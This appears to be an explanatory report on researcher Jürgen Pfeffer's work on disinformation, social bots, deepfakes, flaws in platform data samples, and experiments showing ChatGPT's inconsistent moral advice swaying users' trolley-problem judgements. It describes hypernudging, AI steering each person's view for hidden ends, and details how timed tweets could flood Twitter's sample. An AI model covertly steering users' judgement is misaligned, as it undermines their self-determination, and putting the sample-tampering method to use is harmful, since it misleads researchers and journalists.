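# Jürgen Pfeffer on generative AI, deepfakes and disinformation

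## What Pfeffer has told the press about fake news, bots and AI

Jürgen Pfeffer (born 1976) holds the Chair of Computational Social Science at the Technical University of Munich. The field uses large data sets and computer methods to study how people and societies behave. Pfeffer studied computer science in Vienna, worked for ten years in consulting and at non-university research institutes, and received a doctorate in business informatics in 2010, according to his profile on the chair's website. He was then a postdoctoral fellow and later an assistant research professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, before moving to Munich in 2016. Much of his work concerns problems on social networks, including fake news, hate speech, polarisation, and the sudden waves of outrage against a person or company that he calls online firestorms. He has also spent more than a decade checking the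 quality of the data that researchers get from the platforms. In 2026 he published a book on AI and democracy with Matthias Pfeffer and Paul Nemitz.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. In 2017 most people used the term "fake news", which usually means disinformation presented as a news report. A social bot is a software-run social media account that appears to belong to a person. Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are generative AI systems that produce language and learn from very large amounts of text. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, recording or video that shows a person doing or saying something they never did or said. The bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, cites estimates that 98 per cent of the deepfakes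 on social media are pornographic and that 99 per cent of the victims are women, although public worry about deepfakes centres on elections.

### The 2017 interview

Pfeffer set out his views on disinformation well before ChatGPT. In 2017, the year after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, the German magazine ÖkologiePolitik interviewed him for a cover feature on fake news. It published the interview under the title *Die Motivation vieler Fake-News-Anbieter ist wirtschaftlich* ("Many purveyors of fake news have an economic motive").

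The interviewer suggested that politicians have always used disinformation and asked what was new. Pfeffer agreed that people have always lied, but named speed and personalisation as the new elements. News, true or false, can now spread across a country or the planet within minutes. He described personalisation as an extreme form of an old practice. Parties have long divided voters into groups, by age or schooling for instance, and written different demands and advertisements for each. Campaigns can now use the information people leave about themselves online to make those groups ever smaller, until each person is a target group of one and receives individually tailored advertising. He added that disinformation can be tailored in the same way.

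Both of these facts concern how false stories are distributed, not how they are made. In 2017, the need to write the stories was a real limit on the second. Campaigns had the data to find a single voter, but somebody still had to write what that voter would read, so in practice they chose among a handful of ready-made versions. Pfeffer's target group of one was therefore a little ahead of its time.

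### The advertising business

Pfeffer then said that many makers of fake news and many bot operators want money, a motive he thought people overlooked. If millions of people read a story online, the page shows them millions of advertisements, and its owner earns tens of thousands of euros.

His two magnitudes are consistent with each other if advertisers pay a few euros per thousand views. In an example with invented figures, which are not Pfeffer's, a site publishes 100 false articles that together bring 5 million advertisement views at 5 euros per thousand, so it earns 25,000 euros. If people write the articles for 50 euros each, the writing costs 5,000 euros and the owner keeps 20,000. If a language model writes them for 10 cents each, the writing costs 10 euros and the owner keeps 24,990. Using the model cuts the cost of writing by a factor of 500 and raises the profit by about a quarter.

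With the same invented prices, the size of the audience does far more to the result than the choice of writer, at least at the top of the range:

| Advertisement views | Income (euros) | Profit, people write (euros) | Profit, a model writes (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 24,990 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 4,990 |
| 50,000 | 250 | −4,750 | 240 |
| 2,000 | 10 | −4,990 | 0 |

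An owner who already had a large audience gains only a little from the saving and can't simply turn it into more readers. Attention won't grow in step with output, because readers have no more time than before and every rival site can use the same model. If it did, the old budget of 5,000 euros would now pay for 50,000 articles and earn the site 12.5 million euros. In the University of Bamberg's *Interview on Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT*, Andreas Jungherr makes the general point to the Science Media Center that the impact of disinformation depends on many factors, of which the difficulty of creating it is only one.

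The cheap writer matters in the lower rows. The owner needs a million views to break even with paid writers, but only 2,000 with a model. So a lot of material that once wasn't worth producing now pays for itself, even though hardly anyone looks at any single piece. These figures leave out hosting, promotion and the owner's own time, which all raise the threshold. Jessica Heesen, in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *How is AI changing society?*, describes a boom in "AI slop", images and videos produced cheaply for quick clicks on platforms such as TikTok. Most of it need not be false. She thinks it affects democracy indirectly, by devaluing the channels of public communication and drawing attention to irrelevant things.

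Someone who publishes fake stories for the advertising income doesn't care whether readers believe a story or how they vote, as long as they open the page. Such people don't fit the usual picture of a propagandist well, and their motive suggests that traffic figures alone are weak evidence of political effect.

### Bots, ballots and voters

The magazine also asked how great the danger was that hackers and disinformation campaigns could decide a German election. Pfeffer said hackers have little room as long as people vote mainly with pen and paper, but tampering can never be completely ruled out with voting machines or online voting. Under the arrangements of 2017, he considered direct manipulation of a German result practically impossible. He said indirect manipulation, by influencing voters, does take place and begins with the parties' ordinary advertising. He also saw more and more targeted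 disinformation, some of it meant to stir up hatred against particular groups in society. Such stories can add to polarisation and so indirectly affect how people vote.

Pfeffer is confident about the count because votes are cast on paper, which no deepfake can alter. He also described how disinformation could influence voters, but gave no estimate of how many votes it affects.

He had described that route more fully a little earlier, in a public talk at Studio im Netz's *18. Gautinger Internettreffen* (2017), a conference on 21 and 22 March. In his slides, *Stimmungsmache mit Fake News und Social Bots*, Pfeffer (2017) described a bot simply as a program that monitors something, waits for an event and then acts. His example read Twitter, waited for a tweet that mentioned the conference, and liked or retweeted it. He also showed a working program for collecting tweets that was fewer than twenty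 lines long. He said that nobody could prevent or ban bots because they are so easy to make. On whether bots could sway elections, he wrote "No, but…", followed by an arrow from polarisation to radicalisation.

The "but" rests on an argument about networks. People make friends with people like themselves and with their friends' friends, so social networks form clusters. Pfeffer imagined a Facebook user, Ann, with 130 friends. Ben posts something, and Ben's friends like it because they resemble him. Many of them are also Ann's friends, so the subject reaches her from all sides, and a view held by one cluster looks to her like everybody's view. Pfeffer summed this up by saying that network effects replace thinking. Even a crude bot can add to the effect, because it can make the crowd look bigger with a like or a retweet, without arguing with anyone. Pfeffer warned the magazine's readers that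 what looks like the opinion of many people may be the work of a skilful manipulator.

Pfeffer thought that such manipulation mainly targeted perception and the media, for instance by distorting rankings of what is popular. He argued that social media would be almost nothing without traditional media, because journalists use Twitter as a kind of radar and then carry what they find there to a much larger public. If so, a bot operator may achieve more by fooling one newsroom than by reaching ten thousand voters. The Munich political data scientist Simon Hegelich, in a September 2017 interview titled *No need to panic*, likewise thought that political opinion now formed totally differently than five years before.

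Pfeffer's boldest claim in the talk was that facts, right or wrong, do not change opinions. He pointed to motivated reasoning, the habit of looking for information that confirms what one already thinks, and gave climate change and vaccination as examples. He concluded that one can do almost nothing against fake news. The claim about facts is surely too strong, since people do sometimes learn that they were wrong. But if it holds, disinformation should convert very few voters, though it could still harden the opinions people already have. That would explain why Pfeffer kept returning to polarisation, and why he could answer "no" on elections and still believe in an indirect effect.

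Pfeffer preferred to speak of a loss of trust rather than a loss of facts. He said people no longer believed the traditional authorities and worked out with one another whom to believe. He advised people to be a little sceptical when in doubt, because not every story on Facebook is true, just as not every rumour at work or in a bar is. He told the magazine that society still had things to learn about the side effects of these technologies, and that he was very confident it would.

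### What generative AI adds

This report's sources for Pfeffer's views since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 are the slides of a 2024 lecture and a research institute's account of a 2025 lecture, not interviews with Bayerischer Rundfunk, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* or other news media.

Pfeffer has since given bots and fake news less prominence. In his 2024 lecture *De-Generative Democracy*, he listed both among the side effects of free speech, alongside hate speech and firestorms. He expected language models soon to generate large parts of all texts and images, and he worried that a handful of companies would control them. With so much material, he thought the main question was who filters what. The tailored advertising of 2017 had grown into what he called hypernudging, a highly individual version of reality that steers a person's thinking or behaviour towards interests the person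 cannot see. He was also no longer confident, and he ended by warning that "our way of life is at risk".

A year later he spoke at LIfBi, an institute for educational research in Bamberg. According to LIfBi's *When ChatGPT calculates morality* (2025), he warned that opaque chatbots such as ChatGPT are more likely to harm their users' moral judgement than to improve it. This is not disinformation, because nobody is trying to deceive the users. His attention had moved from the people who misuse a platform to the systems themselves and the companies that run them.

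Stefan Feuerriegel, who heads the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Management at LMU Munich, is a better guide to the narrower question of how generative AI helps people deceive. In *Artificial intelligence*, an interview LMU published with the date 20 November 2023, he recalled the fake picture of Pope Francis that had gone viral that spring. He said gifted forgers have always been able to fool experts, but in this case one person had quickly made dozens of versions, and such pictures take no special skill. The usual signs of a fake were also disappearing. Generated text had no errors, and although image generators still drew hands with too many fingers, he expected visible improvement within months. He thought that soon nothing in the content itself would reveal a fake.

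Feuerriegel also added a point missing from Pfeffer's account of personalisation, that a model can tailor a false message to readers' religion, gender or political convictions and stir up anger in each group separately. At the invented prices above, 1,000 versions of one story would cost 50,000 euros from paid writers, twice what the whole site earned, and 100 euros from a model. The sender still needs data about the readers and a way to reach them.

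Generative AI changes bots more than it changes articles. The bot that Pfeffer described in 2017 could like and retweet. Programmers could already build bots that held a dialogue, but this was much harder, and most bots were simple. Feuerriegel described bots that write to people personally on Facebook or Twitter and keep a conversation going, and he mentioned fake telephone calls in the voice of a family member. Bots that like posts can create the false impression of a majority. A bot that replies can also pass for an acquaintance, which matters a lot if Pfeffer is right that people now decide what to believe by talking to each other. In the University of Bremen's *Three Years of ChatGPT*, the communication researcher Cornelius Puschmann went further and said that AI-driven bots increase polarisation and erode trust.

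The two Munich professors saw the danger in different actors. In 2017, Pfeffer described the typical faker as someone who wanted advertising money. Feuerriegel was less concerned about private individuals with ChatGPT, who rarely have the reach or even the wish to exert much influence, than about states, citing Russia's propaganda about its invasion of Ukraine. A state agency does not have to break even, so the table above does not limit what it can afford to publish, but it still has to find readers.

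Pfeffer and Feuerriegel also gave different reasons for doubting that fact-checking will help. Feuerriegel said human checkers need up to 24 hours for a story, which may have gone viral by then. He mentioned automatic detection and watermarks, hidden marks that let a platform recognise AI-made content, but a watermark that Twitter can read doesn't help on WhatsApp, and a determined actor can build a model without one. Pfeffer's 2017 view implies that faster checks would not do much good either, because readers who liked a story would keep their opinion anyway. If he was right, flawless prose and perfect pictures would also be less persuasive than Feuerriegel feared. Both men wanted more pressure on the platforms. Feuerriegel told LMU's interviewer that society was not ready for what was coming.

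## Measuring bots and AI-made posts on social media

To calculate the share of bots or synthetic content on a platform, researchers need a total to divide by, and they usually depend on the platform's owner for it. Synthetic content is text, images, sound or video that generative AI makes wholly or in large part. Researchers can seldom see every post, so they work from the part they can obtain, called a platform sample, and infer the rest.

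Pfeffer and Derek Ruths, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, warned in 2014 that many such inferences misrepresented the real world. A bigger sample doesn't correct a bias in how posts get into it, though their colleagues tended to assume it would. The platforms kept that selection process secret and could change it at any time. Ruths and Pfeffer also noted that every major platform had large numbers of bots and spammers posing as ordinary people, which are hard to remove from the data. They recalled the US presidential election of 1948, when telephone polls missed too many of Harry Truman's supporters and the *Chicago Tribune* announced his defeat the day after he won. Pollsters improved their methods afterwards, and Ruths and Pfeffer wanted social media researchers to do the same.

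A bot count can be wrong because the sample contains the wrong share of bots, or because nobody recognises the bots in it. Even a correct count doesn't measure how many people see the bots' posts or how the posts affect what those people believe or do.

### How outsiders could skew Twitter's sample

Pfeffer's work on the problem goes back to his time in Pittsburgh. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu, 2013) compared the free, partial stream of tweets that most researchers used with the Firehose, Twitter's expensive feed of every public tweet. Twitter also gave away what it described as a random 1 per cent of all tweets through its Sample API. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) showed that this sample was not random and that almost anybody could load it with tweets of their choice.

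The sample's weakness was its selection rule. Twitter recorded each tweet's arrival time to the millisecond, and the sample consisted of the tweets that arrived between milliseconds 657 and 666 of any second. Those ten milliseconds are 1 per cent of a second, so the rule is fair as long as tweets arrive at random moments. But a program can time its tweets to arrive in that window. Twitter sent each new tweet's identification number back to the sender, and that number contained the arrival time, so the sender could subtract the sending time to find the delay. If the delay was 120 milliseconds, for example, a tweet sent at millisecond 540 would arrive at about 660 and be included in the sample.

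The team set up 100 accounts and sent about 21,000 tweets shortly before the November 2016 US presidential election. About 210 of them would have appeared in the sample by chance, but 15,207 did. In one experiment with the hashtag #trump, the sample included 1,222 of 2,000 tweets, quadrupling the hashtag's apparent traffic. Anyone who trusted the sample would have inferred that those 1,222 represented about 120,000 tweets. The team had also filled the tweets with cheerful words, and measured positive emotion around #trump rose tenfold.

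Two thousand tweets are very few for a platform of that size, and few ordinary users can have noticed them. But they could fool the journalists, market analysts and political consultants who used the sample to find out what the public was talking about. This fits Pfeffer's 2017 remark that manipulators mainly target perception and the media.

The rule also distorted bot counts even when nobody was trying to manipulate the sample. A bot that posts exactly every 42 seconds does so at almost the same millisecond within the second each time. In *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API*, the researchers ran such a bot for several hours, and none of its tweets appeared in the sample. About 1 per cent of these timer bots instead get a large part of their tweets into the sample.

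In a hypothetical case, 1,000 perfectly regular bots post 100 tweets a day each. A random 1 per cent sample would hold about 1,000 of their tweets, from some 630 accounts. Twitter's sample would also hold about 1,000, but from only 10 accounts, so it would show the right volume of bot tweets but about one-sixtieth as many bots as the random sample. In *Twitter's tampered samples*, a summary for general readers, Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2019) added that Twitter seemed to let corporate users send far more tweets than everybody else, which also inflates their share of the data. They asked the company to make its sampling methods transparent.

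### Collecting everything

Researchers can also avoid a bad sample by collecting all the tweets. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) describes how a group of 80 scholars did this for one day in September 2022. Twitter's search interface for academics didn't accept a request for every tweet, but it did accept a request for all German tweets that lacked a certain word. So the team requested the tweets in each of Twitter's 74 language codes that lacked a long random string of characters, which no tweet contained. They split the day into 86,400 jobs, each covering one second, and started each job ten minutes after its second had passed, so that all tweets had the same amount of time to disappear before they were collected.

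Pfeffer and colleagues collected 374,937,971 tweets from 40.2 million accounts. About 175,000 of those accounts, or 0.44 per cent, had sent half of all the tweets. The share of bots therefore depends heavily on whether one counts accounts or tweets. They counted accounts, using BotometerLite, a program that scores how bot-like an account looks. Nearly 20 per cent of the accounts scored above 0.5. Other researchers had earlier estimated the share of bots at 9 to 15 per cent.

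Collecting complete data does not correct the errors a program makes in recognising bots. If *b* is the true share of bots, *c* the share of bots that the program catches and *f* the share of people it mistakes for bots, the program will flag *c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*) of all accounts. If it catches 80 per cent of bots, wrongly flags 10 per cent of people and flags 20 per cent of all accounts, then about 14 per cent of accounts are bots. If it wrongly flags 15 per cent of people instead, the same result means that less than 8 per cent are bots. These error rates are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on the share of people wrongly flagged, which is difficult to establish when nobody has a reliable list of bots to check against.

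The collection misses bots that never tweet, such as accounts that exist only to swell somebody's follower count. The simple bot in Pfeffer's 2017 talk would have appeared in it when it retweeted a post but not when it liked one. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that only access to Twitter's internal database would allow a fair assessment. The day they studied was ten weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the data can serve as a picture of the platform before text became easy to generate, although they wanted a baseline mainly because Elon Musk was about to buy the company.

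TikTok has no search function that researchers could trick in this way, so Steel, Ruths and colleagues, including Pfeffer, guessed posts' identification numbers for *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025). Each number has 64 binary digits. The first 32 give the second in which the user created the post, and the next ten give the millisecond. Only certain patterns occur in the remaining digits, and the team found 504 worth trying for each millisecond. This makes about 1.8 billion numbers for one hour, nearly all of which match no post. The team spent five months testing these numbers, and those for one minute of every hour of the day, on a cluster of Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers.

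The researchers studied posts from 5 to 6 p.m. UTC on 10 April 2024, a date they chose because it was uneventful. They estimate that their collection is more than 99 per cent complete and that users created 269 million posts that day. Only about 5 million of the hour's 12 million posts were still accessible when the researchers looked.

The study counts only the AI-made posts that carry TikTok's own AI tag, which either the user or the platform can attach. They made up 0.5 per cent of the videos in the minute-per-hour collection, about 9,400 out of 1.88 million, or more than half a million a day among the posts that survived. Steel and colleagues also found AI-made posts without the tag, so the true share is probably higher. The figure can't serve as an estimate of disinformation, because the tag covers AI filters as well as fully generated videos and doesn't show whether a post is true.

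Their rough check for bots found accounts that posted a lot but drew few views. The five busiest accounts each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times within the hour, and together they produced 0.28 per cent of all the videos. Their posts averaged 1.9 views, against about 2,500 for the whole collection, so they received roughly two of every million views. Automated posts do sometimes get watched, though. Posts that appeared exactly at the start of a minute, which suggests scheduling, averaged 3,899 views.

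Pfeffer presented the Twitter collection and the tampering experiment in his 2025 lecture in Bamberg, where he also spoke about ChatGPT's moral advice. His guiding question was "Is this sample good enough?", which is almost the title of the 2013 paper. According to LIfBi, he said the supply of data looks endless but its quality is almost impossible to judge, because its origin is often unclear and researchers cannot recognise falsifications. He concluded that quality-assured samples and methods remain irreplaceable. His own complete collections support this conclusion, since they took 80 people or five months and each covers no more than a day.

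### AI-made falsehoods on X and in German party posts

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) counted AI-made falsehoods on X (formerly Twitter) using Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only if users with differing views rate it helpful. The researchers took all 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They then had a language model read the notes, not the posts, and pick out those that mentioned AI. It identified 6,024 posts, or 7.3 per cent.

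The 7.3 per cent is a share of the falsehoods that users had already caught, not of all posts on X or all falsehoods there. Those caught falsehoods also include satire and honest mistakes, which are not disinformation. A note can mention AI only if its writer noticed it, so a really good fake either gets no note or is counted as an ordinary falsehood. Generated text is probably the hardest to notice. Only 13 per cent of the posts identified as AI-made had no picture or video, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

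In the study's most reassuring result, a language model gave its lowest rating for believability to 77 per cent of the AI-made posts, against 62 per cent of the others. Human coders largely agreed with the ratings in a check. But users had already recognised these AI-made posts as fake, and those that nobody has recognised may be a good deal more believable.

AI-made misleading posts got 40 per cent more impressions (times X displayed the post) than other misleading posts. The difference shrank to 12 per cent after Drolsbach and colleagues allowed for topic, type of media, account size and similar factors. By the raw averages, the 7 per cent of posts that were AI-made drew about 10 per cent of the impressions. Posts in the collection averaged about 2 million impressions, because people mostly write notes about posts that many others are looking at. The comparison is therefore between widely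 seen posts, and the average AI-made falsehood on X may have had hardly any viewers.

Posts with the lowest believability rating also got more likes and impressions than more believable ones, other things being equal. This fits well with the faker Pfeffer described in 2017, who lives off advertising and needs to attract an audience but not to convince it. Politics was the subject of 39 per cent of the AI-made posts and 47 per cent of the others, while entertainment was almost twice as common among the AI-made ones.

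*A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025) deals only with elections and has a much clearer denominator. The researchers downloaded everything that the main German parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the federal election of 23 February 2025, a total of 1,868 images. Four trained coders looked for signs of AI, such as impossible fabrics, strange faces or a sixth finger, and judged 68 images to be AI-made. That is 3.6 per cent, although the paper gives 3.8.

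The researchers then ran the suspicious images through two automatic detectors, which score an image from 0 (not AI) to 1 (AI). The median score was 0.77 from one detector and 0.02 from the other. They stopped using the detectors and kept the human judgements.

The far-right AfD had posted 39 of the 68 images, and AI-made pictures were about half of what it published. The Jusos, the youth organisation of the Social Democrats, had posted 13 and the Bavarian CSU 8. None of the images were labelled, and nearly three quarters looked like photographs. Of the 68, 32 were symbolic pictures and 26 showed "ordinary citizens" who do not exist. Most were therefore not deepfakes, because they did not show a real person. An invented supporter can still mislead voters about who backs a party.

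Coders who look for mistakes will miss an image that has none, and this method will catch less as image generators improve. Only the suspicious images were run through the detectors, not the other 1,800. The coders could also have flagged real images. If they wrongly suspected one in a hundred genuine images, 18 of the 68 would be real. A more serious gap for anyone interested in disinformation is that Geise and colleagues looked only at official party and youth accounts, where a covert campaign is unlikely to publish. They also did not measure effects on voters.

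The figures of 0.5 per cent on TikTok, 3.6 per cent in party posts and 7.3 per cent on X have three different denominators, so they cannot be used to rank the platforms or to show that AI content is increasing.

### From posts to votes

Reach alone doesn't establish the indirect influence on voters that Pfeffer described in 2017. A fake that reaches a million voters and changes one vote in a thousand changes 1,000 votes, but showing the same people ten more versions might not change any more.

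The Bundestag's office for technology assessment reviewed the evidence on deepfakes in *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (2026), by Octavia Madeira and Steffen Albrecht. They found no exact data on how many deepfakes there are and could not tell how sound the few existing studies were. They had the same doubts about estimates that nearly all deepfakes are pornographic.

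Madeira and Albrecht report that people have used political deepfakes almost all over the world, especially around elections. Yet the few published analyses leave it "unclear to doubtful" whether these had any notable effect on public opinion, mainly because the fakes were poorly made and hardly spread. Birrer and Just, whom they cite, also question whether deepfakes used as disinformation have the special persuasive power that Germany's Constitutional Court attributes to sound and moving pictures.

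The sceptics' point about low reach is stronger than their point about poor quality, which describes the technology of a few years ago. Even a perfect fake has to find viewers. Some AI-made posts do reach many people. Going by the figures of Drolsbach and colleagues, those in their collection averaged roughly 2.8 million impressions. These were successful posts from all over the world on many subjects, so they don't refute the sceptics on elections, but they do show that some AI-made falsehoods spread widely.

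Another reply, which Madeira and Albrecht make in the Bundestag report, is that the mere suspicion of forgery can be enough to damage trust in the news and in a shared understanding of reality, even if nobody believes a fake. Political actors often falsely accuse their opponents of using deepfakes. In Gabon in 2019, many people suspected that a video of President Ali Bongo's New Year's address was a fake and that he was gravely ill or dead. Tensions rose, and there was a failed coup. This is only one case, though, and people there already doubted that their president was alive. The general claim about trust is plausible but very hard to test, because researchers have no particular post whose viewers they could compare with other people.

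A fake can also affect an election without changing anybody's opinion. Madeira and Albrecht mention deepfake telephone calls intended to keep people from voting. Pfeffer's 2017 argument about facts and opinions is not reassuring about such calls, because the caller only needs the other side's supporters to stay at home. Even a complete sample of platform data would not include these calls.

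## ChatGPT as an adviser: the 2024 lecture and the experiments

Conversations with a chatbot do not appear in platform data either, but they can change what people think. Pfeffer discussed this influence in *De-Generative Democracy*, a lecture he gave in Vienna on 2 September 2024. According to EURIDICE's *Digital Humanism Summer School Vienna, 2024* (2024), his audience was 31 doctoral candidates and students from various disciplines.

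### What the lecture argued

Pfeffer began by contrasting engineering with politics. Engineers adjust up to trillions of variables until a system scores well on a single measure, whereas Western societies have to keep rebalancing a few principles, some of which conflict. He sorted these principles into fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and asked how AI was affecting each.

Pfeffer's concern about fundamental rights was self-determination. Algorithms already select what people see online and recommend where to go and whom to meet, and the spread of language models, owned by a handful of companies, added to that concern. His concerns about democracy were participation and deliberation, the public discussion in which citizens exchange reasons before a collective decision. His question of who filters what matters here because whoever picks the few texts that people read has power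 over that discussion. The question is more pressing with a chatbot, because the same system writes the answer and leaves things out of it, whereas a search engine at least shows a list of pages by different people.

A nudge steers people by how it presents a choice, without forbidding anything. Hypernudging, as Pfeffer used the word, does this to each person separately and for hidden ends. Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line, and a news app has forty accurate reports about it. The app shows drivers the reports on lost parking spaces, shopkeepers those on the building works, and commuters none of them. Because the reports are accurate, this isn't disinformation in the usual sense, and readers could discover the steering only by comparing their screens. Voters could at least see that the tailored advertising Pfeffer described in 2017 was advertising. His slides give no estimate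 of how common hypernudging is or how well it works. To measure it, an outsider would need to see what each person sees, which is even harder than collecting every tweet.

### An experiment with a runaway trolley

To show that chatbots influence individual judgement, Pfeffer relied on an experiment that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) reported in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it repeatedly whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and changing only the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind.

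A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online and gave each of them one of two versions of the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, diverting it to another track would save them but kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one of ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

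The analysis covers the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The advice shifted judgements in both versions, and on the bridge it reversed the majority. The team repeated the bridge version in May 2023, with 1,269 people in the analysis, and removed ChatGPT's reasons from half of the answers. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, give these percentages of people who thought it right to push the stranger:

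| Experiment | Stated adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with reasons | ChatGPT | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| 2022, with reasons | Moral advisor | 72 | 17 | 55 |
| 2023, with reasons | ChatGPT | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| 2023, with reasons | Moral advisor | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| 2023, without reasons | ChatGPT | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| 2023, without reasons | Moral advisor | 78 | 19 | 59 |

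Removing the reasons from the advice made no measurable difference. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out and justify it to themselves later. Participants who followed ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to it than the others did to the moral advisor, but they rated the same advice as more plausible.

Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot reduced its influence only a little. In 2022, Krügel and colleagues described the effect as almost the same with and without disclosure. That slightly understates the difference in the bridge version, where the gap was 38 points with disclosure and 55 without, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People also underestimated the influence. When asked, 80 per cent said they would have judged the same way without advice, but the judgements they imagined making still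 depended on the advice they had read.

Pfeffer adopted the study's conclusion that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves its users' moral judgment", and later gave a similar warning in Bamberg. "Corrupts" is a strong word for this evidence, because the bridge dilemma has no agreed right answer. No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the figures show how much people's judgments differed between the two kinds of advice, but not how much either kind changed them. Advice presented as coming from a human had at least as much influence as ChatGPT's. Still, people did adopt a position that depended on how someone else happened to phrase a question.

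Neither experiment was about politics. Few people have a settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, but many have held their views on parties or immigration for years. In 2017 Pfeffer claimed that facts do not change opinions. The two positions are compatible if advice works mainly where people have not yet made up their minds, which in politics would mean unfamiliar questions and undecided voters. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, offers some support for such limits. In two studies with a total of 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's on both moral and other questions, but some decisions, including those based on negative emotions, were harder to influence. Krügel's participants also gave their judgments within minutes of reading the advice, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted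 until an election.

### Does a smarter model give different advice?

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl then tested whether ChatGPT's advice changes as models get better at reasoning. Some research on humans links cool deliberation with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall result. The study compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers put each dilemma to each model 1,000 times, naming the dilemma without describing it. They asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and yes was the utilitarian answer to both. The models had to answer yes or no and give the number of deaths.

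| Dilemma and model | Yes (%) | No (%) | Evasive (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Bridge, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 89.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Bridge, o1-mini | 40.1 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 33.1 |

Excluding refusals, o1-mini recommended pushing the stranger in 60 per cent of cases. Pfeffer and colleagues wondered whether more logical models lean towards moral arithmetic because personal rights are harder to quantify. They had not varied the prompts or tested other dilemmas or other companies' models, so they called for a much larger research programme.

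Himmelreich (2026) responded to the call in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* and found that the switch result did not hold up. GPT-4o answered yes in 14 per cent of cases with the original prompt, but in 99 per cent when asked whether it is morally permissible to pull the lever. The low figure apparently reflected evasions and refusals triggered by the request for personal advice, rather than a moral position. The bridge result held up in part. When the prompt described the scene in full, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 recommended pushing in 71 and 43 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o never did. But GPT-4o-mini, also not a reasoning model, called pushing permissible in 92 per cent.

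Other comparisons are also mixed, so the evidence for a general "utilitarian turn" is thin. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that o1-mini had an extreme preference for saving larger groups, but the full o1 model behaved much like GPT-4o. Across the 32 dilemmas in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ was the most utilitarian and the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 was the least.

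Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the original prompt fell from 30 to 14 per cent within nine days, although the model version had not changed. Pfeffer had the same problem with Twitter's sample, because Twitter could change what researchers measured without telling them. OpenAI has since retired o1-mini, and the newest model in Himmelreich's test dates from April 2025, so these figures do not apply to the models people use at the end of 2026.

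Himmelreich worries more about models sharing the same default advice than about their advice changing, because all four models recommended the utilitarian choice on many wordings of the switch dilemma. Consistent advice could affect a society more than the erratic advice of 2022. Going by the 2022 figures for ChatGPT on the bridge dilemma, 44 per cent of users would approve of pushing the stranger if half were advised to push and half were advised not to, compared with 63 per cent if all were advised to push. A chatbot with a consistent political leaning might shift opinion in the same way, but these experiments can't show by how much.

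### Why Pfeffer doubts that labels are enough

Pfeffer concluded in the lecture that transparency is not enough, and his main evidence was the trolley experiment. In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) describe a starker result from their earlier work. People who had to choose between friendship and duty followed an algorithm as much as an impartial human adviser, even after learning that its advice was based on convicted criminals. Pfeffer also asked his audience to guess how humans and AIs score on tests of ethical, linguistic and emotional intelligence, and then asked what their guesses meant for a duty to label. He presumably meant that people who think highly of AI may take the label as a recommendation.

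The experiments concern advice, so they don't show that labelling deepfakes is useless. A label on a deepfake warns viewers that the event may never have happened, which bears directly on whether to believe the video, while a label on advice only identifies its source and doesn't change how good the advice is. Pfeffer's doubt about labelling is more justified for hypernudging, where every item may be true and written by a person, leaving nothing to label.

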